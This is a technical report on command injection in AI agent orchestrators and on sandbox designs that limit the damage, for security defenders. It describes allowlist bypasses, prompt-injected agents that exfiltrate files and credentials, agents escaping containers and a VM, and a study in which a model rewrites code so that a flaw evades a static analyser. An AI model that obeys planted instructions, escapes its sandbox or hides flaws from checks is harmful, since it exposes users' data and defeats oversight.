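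Software should validate untrusted values, but it should still pass them safely. Amazon's first validation pattern for package names had a gap, which an attacker could exploit only because the code still pasted the names into a shell command.

### Why a filter on the command's text is not enough

Some agents still run commands through a shell but inspect each one first. Network-AI, an open-source orchestrator for groups of agents, checked commands against an allowlist of patterns. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-54051 Detail*, the project's security documentation described this allowlist as the main control against a compromised agent.

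An operator could permit Git commands with the pattern `git *`, in which the star stands for any text. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50970 · Npm · Network-Ai* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory, explains how this failed. With a harmless command, the steps are:

1. An agent asks to run `git status; echo MARK`.
2. The filter compares the entire text with `git *`. The text begins with `git` and a space, and the star covers the rest, so the filter approves it.
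3. Network-AI passes the same text to `/bin/sh -c`.
4. The shell ends the Git command at the semicolon and runs `echo` as a second command.

The extra command ran with the permissions of the orchestrator's process. *CVE-2026-54051* (2026), the record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the flaw a score of 9.9. The attack needed only one pattern containing an asterisk to be on the list, and the code that ran commands never called the separate function that determined which ones required approval.

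Network-AI 5.9.1 no longer runs commands through a shell. A stricter pattern would not have fully fixed the problem, because the filter and the shell would still have had separate rules for where a command ends. Network-AI now splits the text into a program and its arguments, respecting quotation marks, and starts the program directly. Before checking the text against the allowlist, it also rejects anything with an unclosed quotation mark or a shell operator outside quotes. A commit message such as `"fix login; update tests"` still works because its semicolon is inside quotes.

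After the repair, an agent can no longer run `grep error notes.txt | wc -l` as one command, because Network-AI rejects the vertical bar. Broad patterns remain dangerous. NVD advises against `node *` and `npm *` because those programs run code by design.

Suwansathit and colleagues found the same underlying problem in OpenClaw when they examined three flaws in its command allowlist that the developers had repaired separately between 22 and 24 February 2026. In each one, OpenClaw checked a command's text, but the shell or program that received the text interpreted it differently. The researchers recommend a filter that works out what the shell will do and refuses any command it can't analyse.

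A filter that interprets commands would be better than one that matches text, but it would be hard to build and maintain. It would need to reproduce the rules of the shell and of every permitted program, and be updated as those programs change. Starting programs without a shell removes the need to reproduce the shell's rules, but the filter would still need to apply each program's rules, because a permitted program may have options that start other programs.

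In 2026 the security company Adversa AI tested 11 popular open-source agents that write code or operate computers, and got past the command filters of 10, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026). Filters that split commands into parts did better than those that searched the raw text, but still missed some attacks. Only Continue, a coding agent that evaluates commands in several ways, blocked everything the company tried. The test didn't measure how much damage the attacks would do, which also depends on whether the agent runs in a sandbox.

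Even a filter that interprets a command perfectly can miss the effects of earlier actions. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Smith in Action* that a filter may check a command but not the contents of a file it runs, which another of the agent's tools may have written. Cursor's flaw was similar, except that the earlier action changed an environment variable rather than a file.

### Finding flaws by following data

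Data-flow analysis, or taint tracking, looks for injection flaws without running the program. The analyser follows outside values from sources, where they enter the code, to sinks, the functions where they could do harm. It raises an alert if it finds a path without an adequate check. In OpenClaw's PATH flaw, one source was the `env` field of a tool call, and the sink was the command string after `sh -lc`.

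Agents make command injection harder for static analysers to detect. According to *Agent Audit* (2026), the widely used analysers Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL don't treat a model's output as an untrusted source. Sun and colleagues wrote 1,232 lines of additional CodeQL queries for tool servers, partly so that CodeQL would treat tool parameters as untrusted sources. An analyser also has to recognise that the item after `sh -c` is a command string, even when it is in an argument list that looks safe.

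Agents also tend to choose tools by name at run time. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that such indirect calls, which are common in Python, cause analysers to miss real flaws and raise false alarms.

When an alert disappears after a repair, the flaw may still be there. In *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) took 172 dangerous data flows that CodeQL had correctly detected in JavaScript packages, mostly path traversal and command injection. They showed a language model each alert and asked it to rewrite one function so that the flaw remained and the change looked like routine maintenance. With three attempts per flow, the model hid 26.2% of the flows from CodeQL, at a cost of about $0.51 per hidden flow.

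Most of these rewrites used library functions that CodeQL only partly covers. Running more analysers helped, but of the rewrites that three different tools could be expected to handle, 53% were missed by all three.

The 26.2% figure comes from edits meant to preserve the flaws, so it doesn't estimate how often genuine attempts at repair fail. When the same model tidied the same functions without seeing the alerts, CodeQL still detected all of the flows. The risk is greater when a developer or a coding agent keeps changing the code until the alert disappears. Cao and colleagues note that GitHub judges its automatic repair tool by whether the alert is gone, whether any new alerts have appeared and whether the project's tests still pass. None of these checks establishes that the flaw is gone.

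### Testing agents with generated prompts

Fuzzing runs a program with many generated inputs and watches for dangerous behaviour. An agent's inputs are sentences, so random characters would rarely make it choose the right tool. AgentFuzz, the system that Liu and colleagues built, works in a loop:

1. It finds chains of function calls that lead to a sink.
2. A language model reads the names of the functions in a chain and writes a request that should make the agent use them.
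3. AgentFuzz sends the request and records how close the agent's code came to the sink.
4. It changes the most promising requests and tries again, until a test value reaches the sink and has a visible effect.

AgentFuzz reports only flaws that it has triggered, which avoids the false alarms of data-flow analysis. Later systems apply similar ideas to more software, including MCP servers, which supply agents with tools. Sun and colleagues use data-flow analysis to locate suspicious code, then generate prompts to confirm each flaw. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for flaws that appear only when an agent uses several tools in sequence. Zha and colleagues also look for such sequences, but a language model proposes the flaws from the code and people check a sample by hand.

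| Study | What the researchers examined | What they confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 20 agent applications | 34 flaws in 14 applications |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 agent applications with 998 tools | 365 flaws in 19 applications, 302 of which needed several tools |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories of MCP servers | 106 flaws |
| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools | 124 of the 150 reports they checked, out of 27,123 |

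These counts cover several kinds of flaw, including path traversal and requests to internal network addresses, so they don't measure command injection alone. The studies also define a flaw differently. Sun and colleagues exclude tools whose purpose is to run commands. Wu and colleagues use a broader definition, and give the example of an agent that downloads a file and runs it, with each tool working as its developers intended. This may explain part of the tenfold difference between their count and that of Liu and colleagues.

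The evidence for flaws that span several tools is fairly strong. Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 of the 20 reports of such flaws in their sample. When they used only the last tool in each sequence, none of the 19 produced the harmful effect, so testing tools one at a time would have missed them.

Sun and colleagues also tested their system on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 without. It raised no false alarms and missed 10 of the flawed servers (7.7%), while two existing scanners missed 64% and 73%. But the system had already discovered the flaws in 67 of those servers before the test. If it found all of those again, it missed 10 of the other 63, or about 16%. That would be a fairer estimate of how often it would miss flaws in unfamiliar software, and still much lower than the other scanners' rates.

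### Tests that keep the repair in place

A regression test checks that a repaired flaw hasn't come back. OpenClaw's original test for its PATH code instead required the exact command string that contained the flaw. Suwansathit and colleagues found a similar test in OpenClaw's Telegram connection. It confirmed that people could gain access through their usernames, which Telegram users can change or give up. The developers had regarded this access as a feature. When the developers repaired the flaw, they kept the test but reversed its expected result.

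A test that demands an exact string has a second disadvantage: it fails when someone replaces one safe implementation with another. It is better to test what happens when the command runs. A developer can temporarily replace `ls` in a test container with a small program that prints the arguments it receives, and then send it names such as these:

- `two words`
- `it's`
- `a"b`
- `$HOME`
- `my logs$(echo MARK)`
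- a name that contains a line break

For each test name, the program should receive the name unchanged as a single argument, or the orchestrator should refuse the request. If the argument differs, a shell has probably interpreted the name. Correct shell quoting, a constant script and an argument list all pass this test, but pasting the name into the command text fails, with or without double quotes. The developer can easily add thousands of random names.

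The test has to use a real container, since the shell that causes the problem may be inside it. It also needs a separate check that runs the real `ls` on names that begin with a dash. A program that only prints its arguments would treat `--version` like any other name, so it can't show whether `ls` would mistake the name for an option.

OpenClaw already tests some of its behaviour on the host this way. One test adds directories to PATH, runs `echo $PATH` in a real shell and compares the output with the expected path.

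Such tests should call the orchestrator's code directly rather than through a model. Sun and colleagues found that models often tidy unusual values before passing them to a tool, for example by escaping quotation marks or removing semicolons. A test that relied on a model could therefore pass even though the code was unsafe.

### How quickly do patches reach users?

Unlike users of a hosted service such as Codex, people who run an agent themselves have to install each patch. The advisories for these flaws list the release that contains each patch, but not how many installations have received it. The records do show several reasons why a patch might arrive late.

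Operators may learn of a flaw late. Positive Technologies dates the Network-AI advisory, which contained a working demonstration, to 19 June 2026, but NVD published the CVE record on 20 July. Operators whose tools rely on CVE records could have learned of the flaw a month late. Some flaws may never trigger such an alert. Sun and colleagues found 106 flaws, which had led to 67 CVE numbers by the time they published.

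Operators may also postpone an update that could break something. After its Telegram fix, OpenClaw no longer accepted usernames in the list of permitted people. This would have locked out legitimate users, so the developers added a command that replaces each username with the account's permanent number. An operator whose agents depend on pipes has a similar reason to postpone Network-AI 5.9.1.

Libraries add another step. If an application includes llm-sandbox, its developers have to adopt the repaired version before their users can install it.

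Download counts measure uptake only roughly. The npm registry publishes them for each version of a package, but automated systems may download the same version many times, and an installation that nobody updates doesn't appear in the new figures.

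## Which sandbox designs limit the damage of an injected command?

Developers can't be sure they have found every injection flaw in an orchestrator, so operators also need to limit what an injected command can do. The most direct way is to remove any files, keys and network connections that the task doesn't need from the sandbox. Stronger isolation, such as a microVM, makes it harder for the command to escape to the host, but neither measure helps if a shell on the host runs the command.

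### Settings for an ordinary container

Docker can apply most of the basic restrictions when it creates a container:

```
docker run --rm --user 1000:1000 --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --network none -v /home/user/project:/workspace -w /workspace \
  agent-image sh -c 'cat notes;echo MARK'
```

If the orchestrator has pasted the file name `notes;echo MARK` into the last line, the container's shell still runs `echo`. The settings don't prevent the injection, but they restrict what a more harmful command could do in its place:

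| Design choice | What it stops | What it leaves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user instead of root | Changing files that belong to root | Everything the agent's own account can read or change | The agent can't install system packages |
| No special kernel permissions | Using root's powers, or regaining them through another program | Ordinary access to files and the network | Some tools, such as network diagnostics, stop working |
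| System-call filter | Requests to parts of the kernel that programs rarely need | Flaws in the parts that stay available | A strict filter can break debuggers and unusual programs |
| Read-only file system | Replacing installed programs or startup files | Changes to the project and to temporary files | Operators have to build tools into the image beforehand |
| Narrow mounts | Reading other projects or the user's login keys | Reading or destroying the mounted project | The agent can't use files elsewhere |
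| No Docker socket | Taking control of the host's Docker service | Other routes to the host | The agent needs another way to build images or start a test database |
| One short-lived container per task | Changes inside the container that would affect later tasks | Changes to mounted files, and data the command has already sent out | Each task starts without the previous task's downloads |
| No outgoing network | Sending data to an outside server | Damage within the container and its mounts | Downloads and calls to online services fail |

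A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for example to open a file. Docker filters system calls by default, but loosely. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) confirmed an older finding that the filter blocks about 44 of more than 300 system calls.

Eykholt and colleagues found several of these restrictions missing on the platform where users designed their own agents. Its containers could connect to any outside server, and the platform filtered few system calls. The containers also held certificates and internal service addresses. Files carried over from one container to the next, so one user might have been able to read what another user's agent left behind.

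Ordinary containers can be effective at preventing escapes if operators avoid configuration mistakes. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026) describes a test of eleven containers by Escape, the company that sponsored the article. AI agents with a shell inside each container tried to read a file on the host. Nine containers had a configuration mistake, and at least one model escaped from each of them. No model escaped from the other two, a hardened ordinary container and a similar one with stronger isolation. Each attempt had a budget of only $2, so the result is weak evidence about attackers who have more money or know of an unpublished kernel flaw.

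### Limiting the outgoing network

Many tasks need some network access, for example to download a library. Operators can allow this through a proxy, a program that forwards only permitted requests, and close every other route out of the container.

The proxy usually compares each destination with an allowlist, so an attacker can still get data out through an allowed address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes such an attack on Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. The agent followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork had to connect to Anthropic's servers to reach the model, so their address was on the allowlist and the proxy let the upload through.

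Anthropic now runs a proxy that accepts only requests with the session's own key. The company concluded that allowing access to a destination allows everything a program can do there. An operator who allows a code-hosting site, for example, may also allow uploads to a stranger's repository.

A permitted server can also pass data on to one that isn't permitted. In October 2026, the security company AIR reported such a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that a specially made digital certificate could cause a permitted server to send data to an attacker's server. The sandbox never connected directly to the attacker's server, so its network filter did not block the transfer. Vercel had no patch at the time, and AIR had found no evidence of attacks.

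### Keeping credentials outside

A network filter is less critical if the sandbox contains no keys worth stealing. An agent may still need a key to call a model or copy a private repository, and a credential proxy lets it use the key without holding it:

1. A program in the sandbox sends a request without the real key.
2. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, checks whether it permits the request.
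3. It adds the key and forwards the request to the service.
4. It returns the service's answer to the sandbox.

If a proxy outside the sandbox holds a key, an injected command can't copy it. This design would have protected the GitHub token in the attack on Codex. However, the command can still send requests through the proxy while the sandbox is running, and if the key allows deleting a repository, the command may be able to delete one. The proxy therefore has to limit the operations it forwards, or the operator has to choose a key with narrow permissions. Anthropic's cloud service for its coding agent, Claude Code, keeps the user's GitHub token in a proxy and gives the sandbox a more limited credential for repository access.

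A proxy can also save users from repeated logins. The consultancy INNOQ (2026) describes a microVM sandbox where users log in to each provider once and the proxy then supplies the keys for all their virtual machines.

An internal exercise at Anthropic illustrates why a sandbox should keep credentials where the agent can't read them. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt that looked like routine instructions. In 24 of 25 runs, the agent read the employee's cloud credentials and sent them to an outside server. The instructions came from the user, so there was little to mark them as suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the network and on readable files would have prevented the theft.

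### From a system call to the host's kernel

The files, keys and network access available in a sandbox determine what an injected command can do there. Whether the command can escape depends partly on how much of the host's kernel it can reach.

In an ordinary container:

1. The request goes directly to the host's kernel.
2. That kernel checks the system-call filter and the process's permissions.
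3. It opens the file. If the code that does this has a serious flaw, the command may be able to take over the host.

gVisor puts another program, called the Sentry, between the container and the host's kernel. As Docker explains, it works like this:

1. The Sentry intercepts the request.
2. It handles the request with its own version of Linux's file, network and memory functions.
3. If it needs the host's kernel, for example to read from the disk, it makes a separate, tightly filtered call.

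An attacker would normally need a flaw in the Sentry and then another in the small part of the host kernel that the Sentry can reach.

In a microVM:

1. The request goes to the microVM's own kernel.
2. That kernel handles it. To read from the disk, it uses a virtual disk.
3. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, supplies the virtual disk and makes the necessary calls to the host's kernel.

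To reach the host from inside a microVM, an attacker would usually have to take control of the microVM's kernel and then exploit a flaw in the virtual machine monitor or in the host's virtualisation support.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured five products with their default settings. They counted the kinds of system call that reached the host during a data-analysis task and checked whether programs inside the sandbox could reach 14 kernel features that past attacks had used. They also tried to read 28 details about the host, such as its processor model.

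| Product | Isolation | Kinds of system call on the host | Risky features within reach (of 14) | Host details exposed (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | MicroVM | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| e2b | MicroVM | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 25 | 11 | 0 |
| gVisor | Separate program that handles system calls | 41 | 5 | 2 |
| daytona | Ordinary container | 62 | 11 | 10 |

The microVMs made the fewest kinds of calls to the host's kernel. Arrakis had the worst exposure to risky features, partly because programs inside it could reach the interface for creating more virtual machines. However, most of the features that programs can reach in a microVM belong to its own kernel, so an attack on them would normally give control of the microVM, not the host.

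Daytona runs its containers in privileged mode, without Docker's system-call filter, so its figures don't show how a well-configured container would perform. A hardened container would probably have done better on risky features, although it would still share the host's kernel.

A microVM also needs updates. In May 2026, the self-hosted version of e2b used a virtual machine monitor that e2b had not updated for 399 days. Arrakis had last updated its monitor in February 2025. Microsandbox's engine had no published vulnerabilities, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no published academic study of it and no regular fuzzing, so the lack of published vulnerabilities is poor evidence of safety.

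Slower start-up is a minor drawback of stronger isolation. According to the security company Pillar Security, Daytona's containers start in about 90 milliseconds and E2B's microVMs in about 150, a negligible difference for a task that lasts minutes. A microVM also needs memory for its own kernel and a computer that supports virtual machines. gVisor can slow down programs that make many system calls, and some programs need Linux features it doesn't reproduce. Isolation can also hide an attack. Anthropic's business customers found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so they had to rely on logs exported afterwards.

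### An escape from a virtual machine

In July 2026, researchers at the company Accomplish AI reported that they had got Claude Cowork out of a Linux virtual machine on a Mac. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reports that they used a Linux kernel flaw that the kernel's developers had fixed in mid-June. The agent could then reach files on the Mac, potentially including login keys.

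A flaw in the virtual machine's kernel would normally give an attacker control of only that machine, so the escape to the Mac probably also involved something the two shared. Accomplish AI's advice to restrict the agent's access to folders is consistent with this. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine, and only two would still work if the agent became root inside it.

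When choosing which folders to share, operators should therefore assume that an attacker may control the whole virtual machine. They also have to update its kernel, which is easy to forget when the host updates itself. Anthropic reportedly now runs Cowork in its own cloud by default, but people who run it locally still depend on these precautions.

### Choosing between products

*Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), written for the company Kudelski Security, compares nono, OpenShell, Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox, four products that take two approaches to the kernel.

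Nono and OpenShell restrict processes that share a kernel with the rest of the system. On Linux, both use Landlock, a kernel feature that limits which files a process can access. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) explains that nono's limits last for the life of the process, so an injected command can't lift them. NVIDIA, which develops OpenShell, says the sandbox also filters system calls and blocks every outgoing connection that the operator has not declared.

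Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox use microVMs. Sekaran and Selajev explain in *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers* that each Docker sandbox also has its own private Docker service. This removes a common reason for mounting the host's Docker socket. An injected command that takes over the private service gains control of only the containers inside that microVM.

Neither approach protects secrets that the sandbox is allowed to read. TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* describes a test project with a `.env` file containing keys. TNG tried six kinds of attack on nono, Claude Code's built-in sandbox and two sandboxes of its own. None of the four blocked every attack, though TNG judged each better than no sandbox.

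### Three injections against the same designs

The file name `notes;echo MARK` can lead to a command in three places:

- **Container:** The container's shell parses the name and runs `echo` there.
- **Host shell:** The orchestrator pastes the name into a line for a shell on the host, which runs `echo` there.
- **Trusted host program:** The container's shell runs an injected command that writes `echo MARK` into one of the project's scripts. A code editor on the host later runs the script.

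Each design choice limits the damage in some of these places but not others:

| Design choice | Container | Host shell | Trusted host program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user, fewer permissions, system-call filter | Makes damage and escape harder | No help | Little help, because editing a project file needs no special permission |
| Read-only file system | Protects installed programs | No help | Helps only if the project is read-only too |
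| Narrow mounts | Protects files elsewhere on the host | No help | Reduces the number of files that host programs might trust |
| No Docker socket | Closes a direct route to the host | No help | No help |
| Short-lived container | Removes changes made inside it | No help | No help, because the script remains in the project |
| Outgoing network limits | Makes it harder to send data out | No help, unless the host has limits too | No help, unless the host has limits too |
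| Credential proxy outside the sandbox | Keeps keys out of reach | No help if the command can read the proxy's keys | No help if the command can read the proxy's keys |
| gVisor or microVM around the container | Makes escape harder | No help | No help |
| Virtual machine around the orchestrator as well | Adds another barrier | Confines the command to that machine | Helps only if the editor runs in that machine too |

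A stronger container makes no difference when the injected command runs in the host's shell, as with CVE-2025-53372 in node-code-sandbox-mcp. Andronchik and Lokhmakov excluded attacks on the orchestrator from their study, so their favourable results for microVMs don't apply to such flaws.

Fixing the trusted host program has to involve changing what it accepts. Anthropic received three reports of attacks on Claude Code that worked before the user had agreed to trust a project. In the simplest attack, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, and those settings could make it run a command. Claude Code now reads them only after the user agrees to trust the project.

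Operators can also stop the sandbox from writing to the files host programs are most likely to run. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a tool that restricts a whole process, blocks writes to shell startup files and to Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. On Linux, it lists the files to protect at launch, so it doesn't protect a repository the agent creates later. Anthropic advises users to review such files after the agent has worked unattended.

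### Where should the orchestrator run?

An orchestrator outside the sandbox can keep its keys, rules and logs away from the commands it runs inside. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) recommends this arrangement and provides three prototypes, in which commands can access only the folders and network addresses the user allows. But an orchestrator that runs directly on the user's computer leaves that computer exposed to host-shell injection.

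Cowork's agent loop originally ran inside the virtual machine. No process outside had the authority to let a command run without restrictions, so a misleading prompt or a careless click couldn't grant an exception. But any failure in the virtual machine made Cowork unusable, so its developers moved the loop outside and left the agent's code running inside. Anthropic says this had little effect on security because the virtual machine still restricts that code. That is reasonable for commands that reach the virtual machine, but it depends on the loop never building an unsafe command on the host.

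The safest arrangement has two layers:

1. A virtual machine contains the orchestrator and a private Docker service.
2. Inside that machine, the agent's commands run in a separate container without access to the private Docker service.
3. The credential proxy and the network filter run outside the virtual machine.

When the orchestrator runs in a virtual machine, with the sandbox container inside it, a command injected through a file name runs in the container, and one injected into the orchestrator's shell runs in the virtual machine. Either command must still escape the virtual machine to reach the host. The program that starts the virtual machine must remain on the host, but it can be small and doesn't need to accept branch names or file paths from a repository.

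This takes more work to maintain than a single container, and a developer who uses an agent only on their own trusted code may not need it. It makes more sense for a service with many users, or for an agent that works unattended on other people's repositories. A separate user account for the orchestrator takes less work, but it helps little if that account can control an ordinary Docker service.

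### What the official guidance recommends

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code recommends a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime for any session in which the agent acts without asking permission. It also advises against running these sessions as root, and on Linux and macOS Claude Code will not start in this mode under a root account. For operators who use their own containers, it recommends reviewing which files the agent can change, which credentials it can reach and which network connections it can make.

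According to the documentation, Claude Code's built-in command sandbox restricts shell commands, but the agent's file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points) still run directly on the host. Anthropic therefore considers the sandbox insufficient on its own for unattended work. Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation and recommends one where an organisation's policy requires a separate kernel.

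This is a vendor's advice about its own product, but others give similar advice about agents in general. *Sandboxed execution for coding agents* (2026), from the consultancy Thoughtworks, calls sandboxing "a sensible default rather than an optional enhancement" and recommends limits on files, network access and computing resources.

### Friction and the SideKernel study

A sandbox limits damage only if people keep using it. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Only 26 of those 68 (38%) currently used a sandbox. Another seven had stopped using one, and six of those seven said the security benefit was not worth the effort.

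The most common complaints among the 33 current and former users were setting up their tools again and getting network connections to work, which eight people mentioned in each case. Seven mentioned sharing files with the host, and four said the sandbox was slow. Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it, and only four had looked into it and found it too difficult.

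The survey was small and informal, and a third of the agent users worked in security. Prasakis expects adoption among developers in general to be even lower.

Prasakis then built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs that tries to remove these obstacles. One command starts a microVM with the current folder mounted and Claude Code already installed. A credential proxy on the Mac supplies the agent's key. If the agent needs another file, it can send a request from inside the microVM, which the user approves on the Mac. The agent can also block all outgoing traffic except its connection to the model, but it needs the user's approval to lift the block, so an injected command could not loosen the network limits on its own.

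Prasakis compared SideKernel with four similar products on 23 tests of convenience, such as whether a user could paste an image into the sandbox. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes passed 19 each, and Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM passed 12 each. Prasakis developed SideKernel and designed the tests, which may have favoured it. The tests didn't include attacks on the sandboxes, and nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security. Prasakis also didn't measure how much SideKernel's microVM slows programs down.

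Besides improving security, a sandbox can reduce how often an agent interrupts its user, which strengthens the case for adopting one. Claude Code originally asked for permission before writing files, running commands or using the network, and users approved about 93% of the requests. Anthropic found that people paid less attention as the requests accumulated. After it added a sandbox that let most commands run without approval, requests fell by 84%.

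Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw and three similar agents, including one designed for security and one that wraps an existing agent in a sandbox. Several protections failed in practice, and they concluded that running such agents safely requires detailed knowledge of the system. Default settings therefore matter a great deal, because many users will never change them.

Convenient defaults can also weaken a sandbox. SideKernel lets the agent change or delete anything in the current folder and automatically makes network services in the microVM available on the Mac. Prasakis accepts both risks for convenience, and acknowledges that a malicious agent could use the second to offer the host a harmful service. Outgoing traffic is also unrestricted unless someone turns it off, so an injected command could send the whole project to an outside server without escaping the microVM.
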